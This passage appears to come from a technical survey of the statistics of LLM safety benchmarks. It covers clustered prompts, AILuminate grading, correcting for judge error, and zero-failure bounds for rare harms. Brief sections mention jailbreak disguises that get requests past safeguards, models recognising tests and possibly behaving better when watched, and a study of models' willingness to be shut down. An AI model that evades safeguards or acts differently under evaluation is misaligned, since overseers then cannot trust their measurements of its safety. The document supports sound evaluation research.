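Survey statisticians express the loss from dependent observations as a single factor. Suppose that each cluster contains m observations, and any two in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a cluster's average has m terms for the observations themselves and m(m − 1) for the pairs, so it is

(σ²/m)·(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. For repeated answers, each question is a cluster and ρ is σ_B²/(σ_B² + σ_W²). GPT-5's medium-risk answers have a ρ of 0.67 and a design effect of about 68, so the 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 15, as the table showed. The effective sample size of k clusters never exceeds k/ρ, however large m becomes.

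Prompts that share a scenario or template, as in SoSBench, also form clusters, even without repeats. The required sample size is then the usual one, such as 393 prompts per category for a small effect, multiplied by the design effect. If the evaluator writes seven variants of each scenario and ρ is 0.2, each category needs 865 prompts from 124 scenarios. If ρ is 0.8, it needs about 2,280 prompts from 326 scenarios, which is only 67 fewer scenarios than if each had a single prompt.

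In the analysis, clustered standard errors make the correction without anyone having to estimate ρ. The usual formula squares each observation's deviation from the overall average and then adds up the squares. The clustered version first adds the deviations within each cluster and squares the totals:

SE² = (1/n²)·Σ (total deviation in each cluster)²

The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one if observations within a cluster are independent, because their deviations mostly cancel, but it is larger if they all deviate in the same direction. GPT-5's medium-risk rate has an ordinary standard error of 1.5 points and a clustered one of 12.4. The formula gives too low a value when there are few clusters, and multiplying the variance by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of clusters, raises 12.4 to 13.1. Miller proposed clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations in the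 same paper as the sample-size formula. Wang's noise measurements do not include them.

If the clusters are equal in size, analysing the cluster averages gives the same answer. You can also resample whole clusters. Kaplan (2026) does this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which studies how further training changes a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to be shut down. Two of the tests have 30 questions in six wordings each, and Kaplan counts each test as 30 units, not 180. A hierarchical model can also handle dependent prompts by estimating the variance at each level.

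### CuRSE-Bench: 10,709 prompts from 1,452 sources of harm

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) studies image-generation requests that look harmless to most people but are offensive in one part of the world. Each prompt starts from a "harm vector", a documented symbol, gesture or practice together with its harmful meaning in one region. The culture-specific part of the benchmark is built from 1,452 vectors. A language model turned each vector into several everyday scenes, which gave 10,709 prompts, or about 7.4 per vector.

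If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.2 between scenes built on the same symbol, the design effect is 1 + 6.4 × 0.2, or about 2.3. The 10,709 prompts then have an effective sample size of about 4,700.

The researchers tested whether a judge without cultural knowledge underrates the harm of such prompts. One language model scored each prompt for harm from 0 to 10, once with a description of the region's history and norms and once without. The average score was 7.74 with the description and 6.92 without, a gap of 0.82. There was almost no gap on 2,648 control prompts whose harm is obvious in any culture.

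Jang and colleagues then checked the result by cluster. They grouped prompts that had the same documented explanation of the harm, averaged the gap within each of the 1,410 clusters, and tested those averages. The gap was still clearly above zero, at 0.80 with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.86.

Their figures also show that prompts in the same cluster are strongly correlated. The gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.32 points across individual prompts and about 1.19 across cluster averages. If prompts in a cluster were independent, averaging seven or eight of them would have reduced the standard deviation to about 0.48. The implied correlation is close to 0.8, well above the illustrative 0.2, so the 10,709 prompts give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

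With an effect this large, even 1,700 is enough for the overall result. Clustering matters more within categories. The benchmark crosses six regions with ten kinds of harm, and Jang and colleagues tested each of the 60 combinations with Holm's correction. They found a significant positive gap in 42 combinations when they counted prompts but only 23 when they counted clusters, and they base their claims on the 23. Hate-related prompts for East Asia, for example, had a gap of 0.50 over 251 prompts, but these came from 34 clusters and the corrected p-value was 0.10. Sexual content for North America had ten prompts in three clusters, and three clusters cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 in the Wilcoxon test they used.

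Jang and colleagues take it as a sign of robustness that the standardised effect size is slightly larger by cluster (0.67) than by prompt (0.62). This increase is weak evidence, because averaging reduces the spread that the gap is divided by. The interval from 0.74 to 0.86 is better evidence of robustness.

### What repeats and new prompts both leave out

Repeating questions or adding new ones does not remove errors caused by the choice of judge or grading instructions. In the Ash study, for example, GPT-4o may misgrade a certain kind of cautious reply every time.

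*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much such choices add to the uncertainty. Messing varies the judge model, the wording of the instructions and the temperature in a small pilot, splits the variance among them, and then projects the standard error of other designs. In the paper's safety and political-ideology examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Kaplan cites the same work for a range of 40% to 60%, which may come from an earlier version. By Messing's current figures, a correct confidence interval would be two to three times as wide as the usual one.

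The safety example uses 141 answers to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 21%. Random variation between repeats contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many judge calls. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats required 120 times as many calls as the original design and gained only about another 5%. Messing counts each answer as a separate item, although the 141 answers are four models' replies to just 36 prompts, so even the corrected standard error may be too small for a claim about new prompts.

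The largest source of error differs between studies, so a pilot on the actual benchmark is a better guide than another study's result. Kaplan, for example, found that the tested model's variability added more noise than the judge did, and recommends spending on more questions before spending on a better judge.

Some published error bars reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. One of Messing's examples is the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 computer tasks. Four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models are clearly separated by its intervals, but none are when the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and for differences in the software that runs the agents. Messing advises readers to treat any interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

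Stamatis and colleagues use repeats more carefully elsewhere in the same paper. They randomly sampled 20,000 real conversations with Ash and had a language model check each one four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. They combined the four checks into one decision about whether to flag the conversation, so the sample size stayed at 20,000. Clinicians then reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's separate risk detector had missed and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of these, Ash had still pointed the user to crisis services.

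## MLCommons AILuminate: grading twelve hazards, and the errors of the judge

The AILuminate prompts in Messing's example come from a much larger benchmark. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, built it to grade general-purpose chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 harm categories, called hazards. The official test set has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, kept private so that developers cannot train on them. There is also a practice set of the same size and structure. MLCommons now lists 12,000 private prompts per language, with published results for English and French.

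The description of the prompt sets gives no statistical reason for choosing 1,000 prompts. Three suppliers wrote roughly equal shares of the prompts in every hazard, which avoids SORRY-Bench's problem of having one collector per category. Suppliers could generate variants of a new prompt, so the 1,000 prompts may provide less information than 1,000 independent ones.

### Five grades and a reference

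AILuminate turns the unsafe-response rate into one of five grades, for each hazard and overall:

| Grade | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning those with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. According to MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the accessible model Gemma 2 9B earned a Very Good. It therefore had at most half the reference rate, and using the better of the two scores would have at least halved the thresholds for the lower four grades.

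Because each hazard has its own reference rate, the grades show where a model is weak compared with its peers, not which hazards it fails on most often. Suppose the reference rate is 1% for weapons and 10% for specialised advice. A model that fails on 1.4% of weapons prompts and 5% of advice prompts gets a Good for weapons and a Very Good for advice.

Every unsafe answer to a hazard's prompts also counts toward that hazard's grade, whatever kind of harm the answer contains. If a model responds to a defamation prompt by helping with a crime, the failure counts toward the model's defamation grade.

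### Can 1,000 prompts separate neighbouring grades?

With 1,000 independent prompts, 10 unsafe answers (1%) give a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.8%, and 100 unsafe answers (10%) give an interval from 8.3% to 12.0%. The first interval is narrower in percentage points but much wider relative to the rate, which matters because the grades depend on a ratio of rates.

| Unsafe answers, model and reference | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | Grades in the interval |
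|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 each | 1.0 | 0.42 to 2.4 | Very Good, Good, Fair |
| 100 of 1,000 each | 1.0 | 0.77 to 1.3 | Good |
| 120 of 12,000 each | 1.0 | 0.78 to 1.3 | Good |

These intervals treat the two models' failures as independent, but both models answer the same prompts, so the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower. Assuming independence, a model that matches the reference on one hazard is securely Good only if each fails on at least about 4.5% of prompts.

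Neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart when the reference is very safe. With a reference rate of 1%, a model with a true rate of 1% belongs in Good and one with 2% in Fair, but 1,000 prompts per hazard give only 46% power to detect the difference between them. If the two rates are 10% and 20% instead, the power is almost 100%. The overall grade uses all 12,000 prompts, which is enough to distinguish even 1% from 2% (last row of the table).

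Ghosh and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, variation in a model's answers, and errors by the judge. They consider judge error larger than either kind of sampling error, and warn that the resulting error band can span several grades.

### Hazard rates from 192 answers

In October 2026 MLCommons published unsafe-response rates for 11 of the hazards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) mainly studies whether disguising a harmful request gets it past a model's safeguards. For comparison, it first tests eight open-weight models with the undisguised prompts.

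They used 24 prompts per hazard, so each rate should come from 24 × 8 = 192 answers. The published rates confirm this, since each corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 192. These counts add up to 234 out of 2,112, or 11.08%, which matches the published overall rate.

| Hazard | Unsafe-response rate | Unsafe answers of 192 | 95% interval, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 3 | 0.5% to 4.5% |
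| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 7 | 1.8% to 7.3% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 10 | 2.9% to 9.3% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 14 | 4.4% to 11.9% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 17 | 5.6% to 13.7% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 22 | 7.7% to 16.7% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 27 | 9.8% to 19.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 27 | 9.8% to 19.7% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 34 | 13.0% to 23.7% |
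| Privacy | 17.71% | 34 | 13.0% to 23.7% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 39 | 15.2% to 26.6% |

If all the answers were independent, 15 of the 55 pairs of hazards would differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction. But the eight models' answers to each prompt form a cluster. For example, the three unsafe answers on violent crimes could all be replies to one prompt. If the verdicts on any two models' answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, 192 answers would carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. Only the widest gap, between violent crimes and sexual content, would then remain significant, by a small margin.

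How the prompts were selected also makes the rates harder to interpret. Maple and colleagues gave the practice prompts to 12 models and kept those that led at least two models to give answers judged unsafe. They favoured the prompts that most models had answered safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 per hazard. Every final prompt had therefore produced answers judged unsafe from at least 16.7% of the screening models. Yet in eight of the 11 hazards, the unsafe rate for the eight tested models was below 16.7%. The tested models may be safer, but some of the unsafe verdicts in the screening were probably due to chance unsafe answers or judge errors that did not recur. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard.

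### How a judge's errors distort a rate

Let s be the share of unsafe answers that the judge marks unsafe (its sensitivity), and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks unsafe (one minus its specificity). The measured rate is then, on average,

measured rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation for correct and incorrect answers. The factor s − f is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

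AILuminate's judge consists of a group of language models and a program that combines their verdicts. MLCommons tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, which means it also flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this bias affects grades much less because the reference rate shares it. The formula seems to support a weaker conclusion, because the constant f cancels in the difference between two rates but not in their ratio.

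Suppose a judge catches 95% of unsafe answers but also flags 5% of safe ones, and the reference model's true rate of unsafe answers is 4%. A model with a true rate of 1%, a quarter of the reference rate, should get a Very Good. Its measured rate would be 5.9%, compared with 8.6% for the reference, a ratio of 0.69, so it would get a Good. A model with a true rate of 12% should get a Poor but would get a Fair. False alarms move grades towards the middle of the scale, and a perfectly safe model could not get an Excellent from any judge that flags much more than 0.1% of safe answers.

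Maple and colleagues tested the judge in their newer benchmark on 859 human-labelled answers to disguised requests. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates cannot apply to the hazard rates in the table. A judge with these error rates would report an unsafe-response rate of at least 37.9% for any model, but the highest rate in the table is 20.31%, and the benchmark's overall rate for disguised requests was only 18.65%. Using the error rates to correct the published rates would therefore give negative numbers. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's own.

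### How many more prompts an imperfect judge needs

If a judge makes errors at the same rates in two categories, the measured gap is s − f times the true gap. At s − f = 0.8, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by about 56% (1/0.8² ≈ 1.56).

That figure holds if the sampling variance stays the same, which is roughly true for rates near 50%. At lower rates, it matters which kind of error the judge makes. The next table compares three judges with s − f = 0.8, for true rates of 10% and 20%. With a perfect judge, the comparison would need 195 prompts per category.

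| Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rates | Prompts per category | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 8%, 16% | 253 | 29% |
| 90% | 90% | 18%, 26% | 418 | 114% |
| 100% | 80% | 28%, 36% | 532 | 173% |

False alarms increase the required sample size more than missed harms do, because most answers are safe and errors on them add more noise. For rare harms, telling a 2% rate of unsafe answers from a 1% rate takes about 2,250 prompts per category with a perfect judge and about 24,000 with one that is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers. A judge tuned to miss as few unsafe answers as possible suits a search for individual dangerous answers, but it makes comparing rates much harder.

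### When the judge errs more in one category

Adding prompts can compensate for the judge's errors only if it errs equally in both categories. Suppose that 10% of answers are truly unsafe in both fraud and hate speech, and that the judge catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the safe fraud answers and 10% of the safe hate-speech answers, the measured unsafe rates will be about 13.5% for fraud and 18% for hate speech. The chance of finding this false gap statistically significant rises from 14% with 100 prompts per category to 79% with 1,000.

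Such errors can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's), and its verdicts made Gemma appear 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The same algebra applies when comparing two harm categories.

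A judge can seem equally good in both groups and still exaggerate the difference between them. On the mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in J between the two models. Their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's verdicts produced a significant gap of 4.6 points.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If people label some of the answers that the judge has marked, an evaluator can estimate s and f and solve the formula for the true rate:

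true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For example, a measured rate of 18% with s = 90% and f = 10% gives a corrected rate of 10%. Lee and colleagues simulated evaluations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers. Intervals calculated from the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while intervals based on the correction contained it about 95% of the time.

Comparing categories requires a labelled sample from each. In Fiedler's biology example, correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and the true ones. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. No correction of this kind can make the comparison reliable with a judge that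 inaccurate.

The labelled sample has its own sampling error, which the interval has to include. With n judged answers, of which a fraction p are marked unsafe, and with labels for m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe answers, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

More judged answers shrink only the first term.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms to test whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit. The test calculates the rate the judge would report if the true rate were at the limit, then lowers it to allow for the uncertainty. Suppose a category must have a true rate below 10%, the judge has s = 90% and f = 10%, and the evaluator has 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, about 20 of them unsafe. At the limit, the judge would report 18%. With a 5% risk of passing an unsafe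 model, the lowered threshold is 14%, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 5%. An evaluator who used only the 200 human labels could pass the category at 6.5%.

In this example, the judge makes the test weaker. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps, and Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for estimating a rate. If the judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers, their condition requires an accuracy of about 93% when the true unsafe-response rate is 10%, and about 99% when it is 1%. Lee and colleagues checked seven language models as judges of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better. None met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

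### Using the labels twice

The correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors. But the labelled answers also give a direct estimate of the unsafe-response rate, and a method called PPI++ uses both. It starts from the rate among the labelled answers and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

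If the judge rates the labelled sample as unusually safe, the adjustment raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human labels. It approaches zero for a useless judge, so the estimate then depends on the labels alone. In Fiedler's biology example, only PPI++ showed a significant lead for Gemma, although it overstated the lead at 15 points.

The next table shows roughly how many answers people would have to label in each category to detect a difference between rates of 10% and 20% with 80% power, if a judge also marks another 1,000 answers per category. Without a judge, people would have to label about 196 answers per category.

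| Judge's accuracy on both safe and unsafe answers | Labels per category, correction by error rates | Labels per category, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 380 | 110 |
| 95% | 130 | 70 |
| 97% | 69 | 47 |

With the 90% judge, 110 labels for each of the 12 hazards comes to 1,320 labels for one model. The judge's errors may also differ between models, and each new model would then need its own labels. A comparison of harm categories depends on separate error rates for different types of response, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work.

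Each method also makes an assumption about how the evaluator chose the labelled answers. PPI++ needs a random sample of the category's answers. Lee and colleagues show that its simpler predecessor becomes biased if the share of unsafe answers differs between the labelled set and the set being measured. The correction by error rates still works when the shares differ, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, which is optimistic. For the judge in the MLCommons report, nine people labelled a first batch of 40 answers and agreed well (0.88, where 1 is perfect), but one person labelled the rest.

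### The judge's instructions

A labelled sample is valid only for the instructions the judge was following at the time. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, the study that reported more than 85% power with 300 items, measured how much verdicts depend on the wording of the safety policy. Four small language models judged records of AI agents at work, first under one policy and then under rewritten versions that three annotators certified as equivalent.

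A judge can give different verdicts on identical input, so the study reran each judge and subtracted the rate of disagreement between runs. Its formula requires 185 items to detect an excess of 5 percentage points over a 5% baseline with 80% power, and 477 items for an excess of 3 points. The formula treats the baseline as known, but the study estimated it from three runs per item. If flips were unrelated to disagreements between reruns, detecting an excess of 5 points would require about 280 items, so the 300 items would still be enough.

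The equivalent rewrites changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond the baseline, depending on the judge. Three of the four results were significantly above zero, but only one exceeded 5%, which the study had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front had a larger effect, changing 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts for three of the judges. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no increase over the baseline.

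Making the policy more lenient changed far more verdicts, between 32% and 71%, and nearly all of these changes were from unsafe to safe, as they should be. A benchmark with a separate policy for each harm category could therefore show a gap between categories that comes only from how the policies are written.

### Oversampling a rare group

The study also tests whether verdicts change mainly on ambiguous cases, where some instability is reasonable, so half of its 300 items are ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the source benchmark. A random sample would have needed about 830 items to compare ambiguous and unambiguous cases as precisely.

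A balanced sample helps to compare groups, but its average no longer estimates the rate for the whole benchmark. If 12% of verdicts changed on ambiguous items and 4% on clear ones, the balanced sample would average 8%, but the rate for the whole benchmark would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%. The evaluator has to weight each group by its true share. At these rates, the weighted estimate has about 40% more variance than one from a random sample of 300.

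The same method can reduce the number of human labels needed when unsafe answers are rare. With a true rate of 1%, a random sample of 200 answers contains about two unsafe ones, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers. People could label all 50, plus a random 150 of the other 950. Each of those 150 would count as 950/150, or 6.3 answers. If they find eight unsafe answers among the 50 and one among the 150, the estimate is 14.3 unsafe answers in 1,000, or 1.4%. Nearly half of that estimate comes from the one unsafe answer the judge missed, so most of the remaining uncertainty is in the unflagged answers, and further labels should go there.

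## Eight test suites and rare harms: what a result of zero failures shows

AILuminate's top grade for a hazard requires an unsafe-response rate of at most 0.1%, which allows one unsafe answer in 1,000. A model with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would have about a 41% chance of earning that grade. When a harm is this rare, even a test with no failures can be weak evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

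If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the limit is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30.

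A clean run on the 500 prompts of a SoSBench domain would put the upper limit at 0.6%, and one on the 1,000 prompts of an AILuminate hazard at 0.3%. For SORRY-Bench's ten prompts the approximation is poor, and the exact limit is 26%. (The 31% given earlier comes from a two-sided interval.)

An evaluator can also start from a failure rate that would be unacceptable and use enough prompts that a model with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing zero failures. This takes 299 prompts for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

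Requiring zero failures also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass that model 80% of the time and reject a 1% model 95% of the time, the evaluator needs about 1,950 prompts and must allow up to 12 failures.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire in later calculations and decisions. Suppose model A had no failures in 100 prompts and model B had five in 1,000. Their upper limits are about 3% and 1%, so a developer who compares limits would choose B, even though A's limit is higher only because its test was shorter. The paper recommends using all available information to form a prior belief, then working with the whole range of plausible rates.

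### How far a clean run shifts the odds

Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs takes up the question of evidence in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper compares two hypotheses: the model has an elevated harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean run of n independent prompts it is

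Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The new odds of an elevated rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. At a rate of 0.1%, zero failures in 520 prompts gives a Λ of only 0.77, so someone who began at even odds would still put the chance of the elevated rate at 44%.

To find the sample size, set Λ equal to the ratio wanted, τ, and solve for n:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

For small p this is about 2·ln(1/τ)/p. Halving the odds takes roughly 1.4/p prompts, and cutting them to a tenth takes 4.6/p.

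| Elevated rate | Clean prompts for a false pass below 5% | To shift the odds by 2 | By 10 | By 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds of an elevated rate must fall before release makes sense depends on where they start and on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If the odds start even, they must fall by a factor of 100. If they start at one to ten, a factor of 10 is enough.

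Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. At that size, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. The paper argues that for such categories, people should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. However, some evaluators may be able to run more prompts. With 700,000 independent prompts, the threshold would fall to 0.0002%.

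### One failure against none

The same comparison works for a single failure in n prompts. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so the ratio is about 2Λ. At 0.1% with 520 prompts, one failure therefore shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while a run with no failures shifts them towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.3.

A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. At lower rates, the single failure is stronger evidence. As the harm gets rarer, the factor for a clean run approaches 1 (no evidence) and the factor for a single failure approaches 2.

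Kaur emphasises that the order reverses at higher rates, so that at 1% a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But both results then favour the safer hypothesis, because 520 prompts should produce about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. The two results favour opposite hypotheses, with the clean run providing stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

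The discussion above is about how often a model fails. One reproduced failure is nearly enough to show that a model can produce a certain harmful output, but no number of prompts without a failure can prove that it can't.

### The audit of eight suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 items each. The next table covers five of them.

| Suite | Items | Upper limit after a clean run | Shift in odds, 1% against 0.5% | Shift in odds, 0.1% against 0.05% | Chance of a false pass at 0.1% |
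|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 7.5 | 1.2 | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 14 | 1.3 | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | over 30,000 | 2.9 | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. According to the paper's summary, current benchmarks fall short by three orders of magnitude for rare harms. That fits AdvBench at a rate of 0.001%, where detecting a tenfold shift would take nearly 900 times as many prompts. At 0.01%, AdvBench is too small by a factor of 89 and SafetyBench by a factor of 22.

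Detecting a difference between two models is harder. The audit assumed harm rates of 8%, 2.5%, 1% and 0.3%, based on published estimates, and simulated each suite's power to detect that a second model had half the rate. At 8%, half the suites had adequate power. At 1%, power ranged from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench, and reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model even with a one-sided test.

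These figures overstate what two of the suites can show. The 250 XSTest prompts that the audit counts are safe requests, which measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur acknowledges both points and includes the suites because people cite them for the same kind of safety claim. But zero failures on either would reveal little about how often a model helps with harmful requests, and SafetyBench is the only suite in the table that could halve the odds at 0.1%.

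The audit also uses each suite's total number of prompts, but a claim about a harm category depends only on the prompts in that category. SafetyBench's 2,100 questions cover seven categories, with 300 in each. HarmBench's smallest category has 22 prompts, and with zero failures on those, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 13%.

### Are the assumed rates realistic?

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the assumed rate, so assuming a rate ten times too high makes the test ten times too small. OpenAI has since published measured rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 GPT-5.4 messages, the grader found 110 with disallowed sexual content, 63 with harassment, 39 with hate, 4.6 with extremism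 and 3.7 with unsafe help with self-harm.

These rates are far below 1%, but they are measured across all real messages, most of which have nothing to do with harm, whereas a test suite consists of requests that invite it. A model could fail on 1% of harmful requests and still produce only a few harmful answers per 100,000 real messages. Anyone using the formulas therefore has to say which rate they mean. Zero failures on test prompts sets no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless the two rates can be linked.

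The extremism results show how weak that link can be. OpenAI tests new models on real prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, but their rates in real use were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000, respectively.

### What counts as a trial

The formulas assume independent trials, and prompts built from shared templates provide fewer independent trials than there are prompts. The rate also depends on whether a trial is a prompt or an answer. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer,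 which is what users would experience.

Asking each question only once can miss harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Olmo-3-7B's single most likely answer was harmful for 0.3% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 17.9% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

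The judge's errors matter more at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 50,000 would, over 10,000 answers per request, flag at least one for about 18% of requests, which is enough to produce Olmo's whole result. A judge that misses harmful answers can also make a run with failures appear to have none.

The judge's standard also determines which answers count as failures. Kaur points out that a stricter judge counts more answers as harmful, which can raise a category's harm rate enough for a result of zero failures to be informative. The result is then easier to establish, but it covers a broader and often milder kind of harm.

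Williams and colleagues allowed for an imperfect search when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, finding none in 700,000 conversations would put the upper limit on the rate of any one kind at 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raised the lowest rate they could claim to detect to 0.0029%, about seven times the rule-of-three limit.

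### Models that recognise a test

Adding more prompts also does not help if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or as tests. It labelled almost 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. Those evaluations covered coding, mathematics and misaligned behaviour rather than lists of harmful requests, but a list of blunt requests for help with crimes may be just as easy to recognise.

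OpenAI's alternative is to take recent real conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write one. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these as tests. The resulting rates differed from those in later real use by a median factor of 1.5, although the worst GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it does not cover the rarest harms either.

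### Getting more from each trial

The likelihood ratio also applies to testing that goes beyond a fixed list of prompts. The chances that the whole procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one replace the two harm rates. In an invented example from Kaur, these chances are 90% and 10%. One attempt that finds no failure then shifts the odds toward the model being acceptable by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts do at a rate of 0.1%. If the chances are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5.

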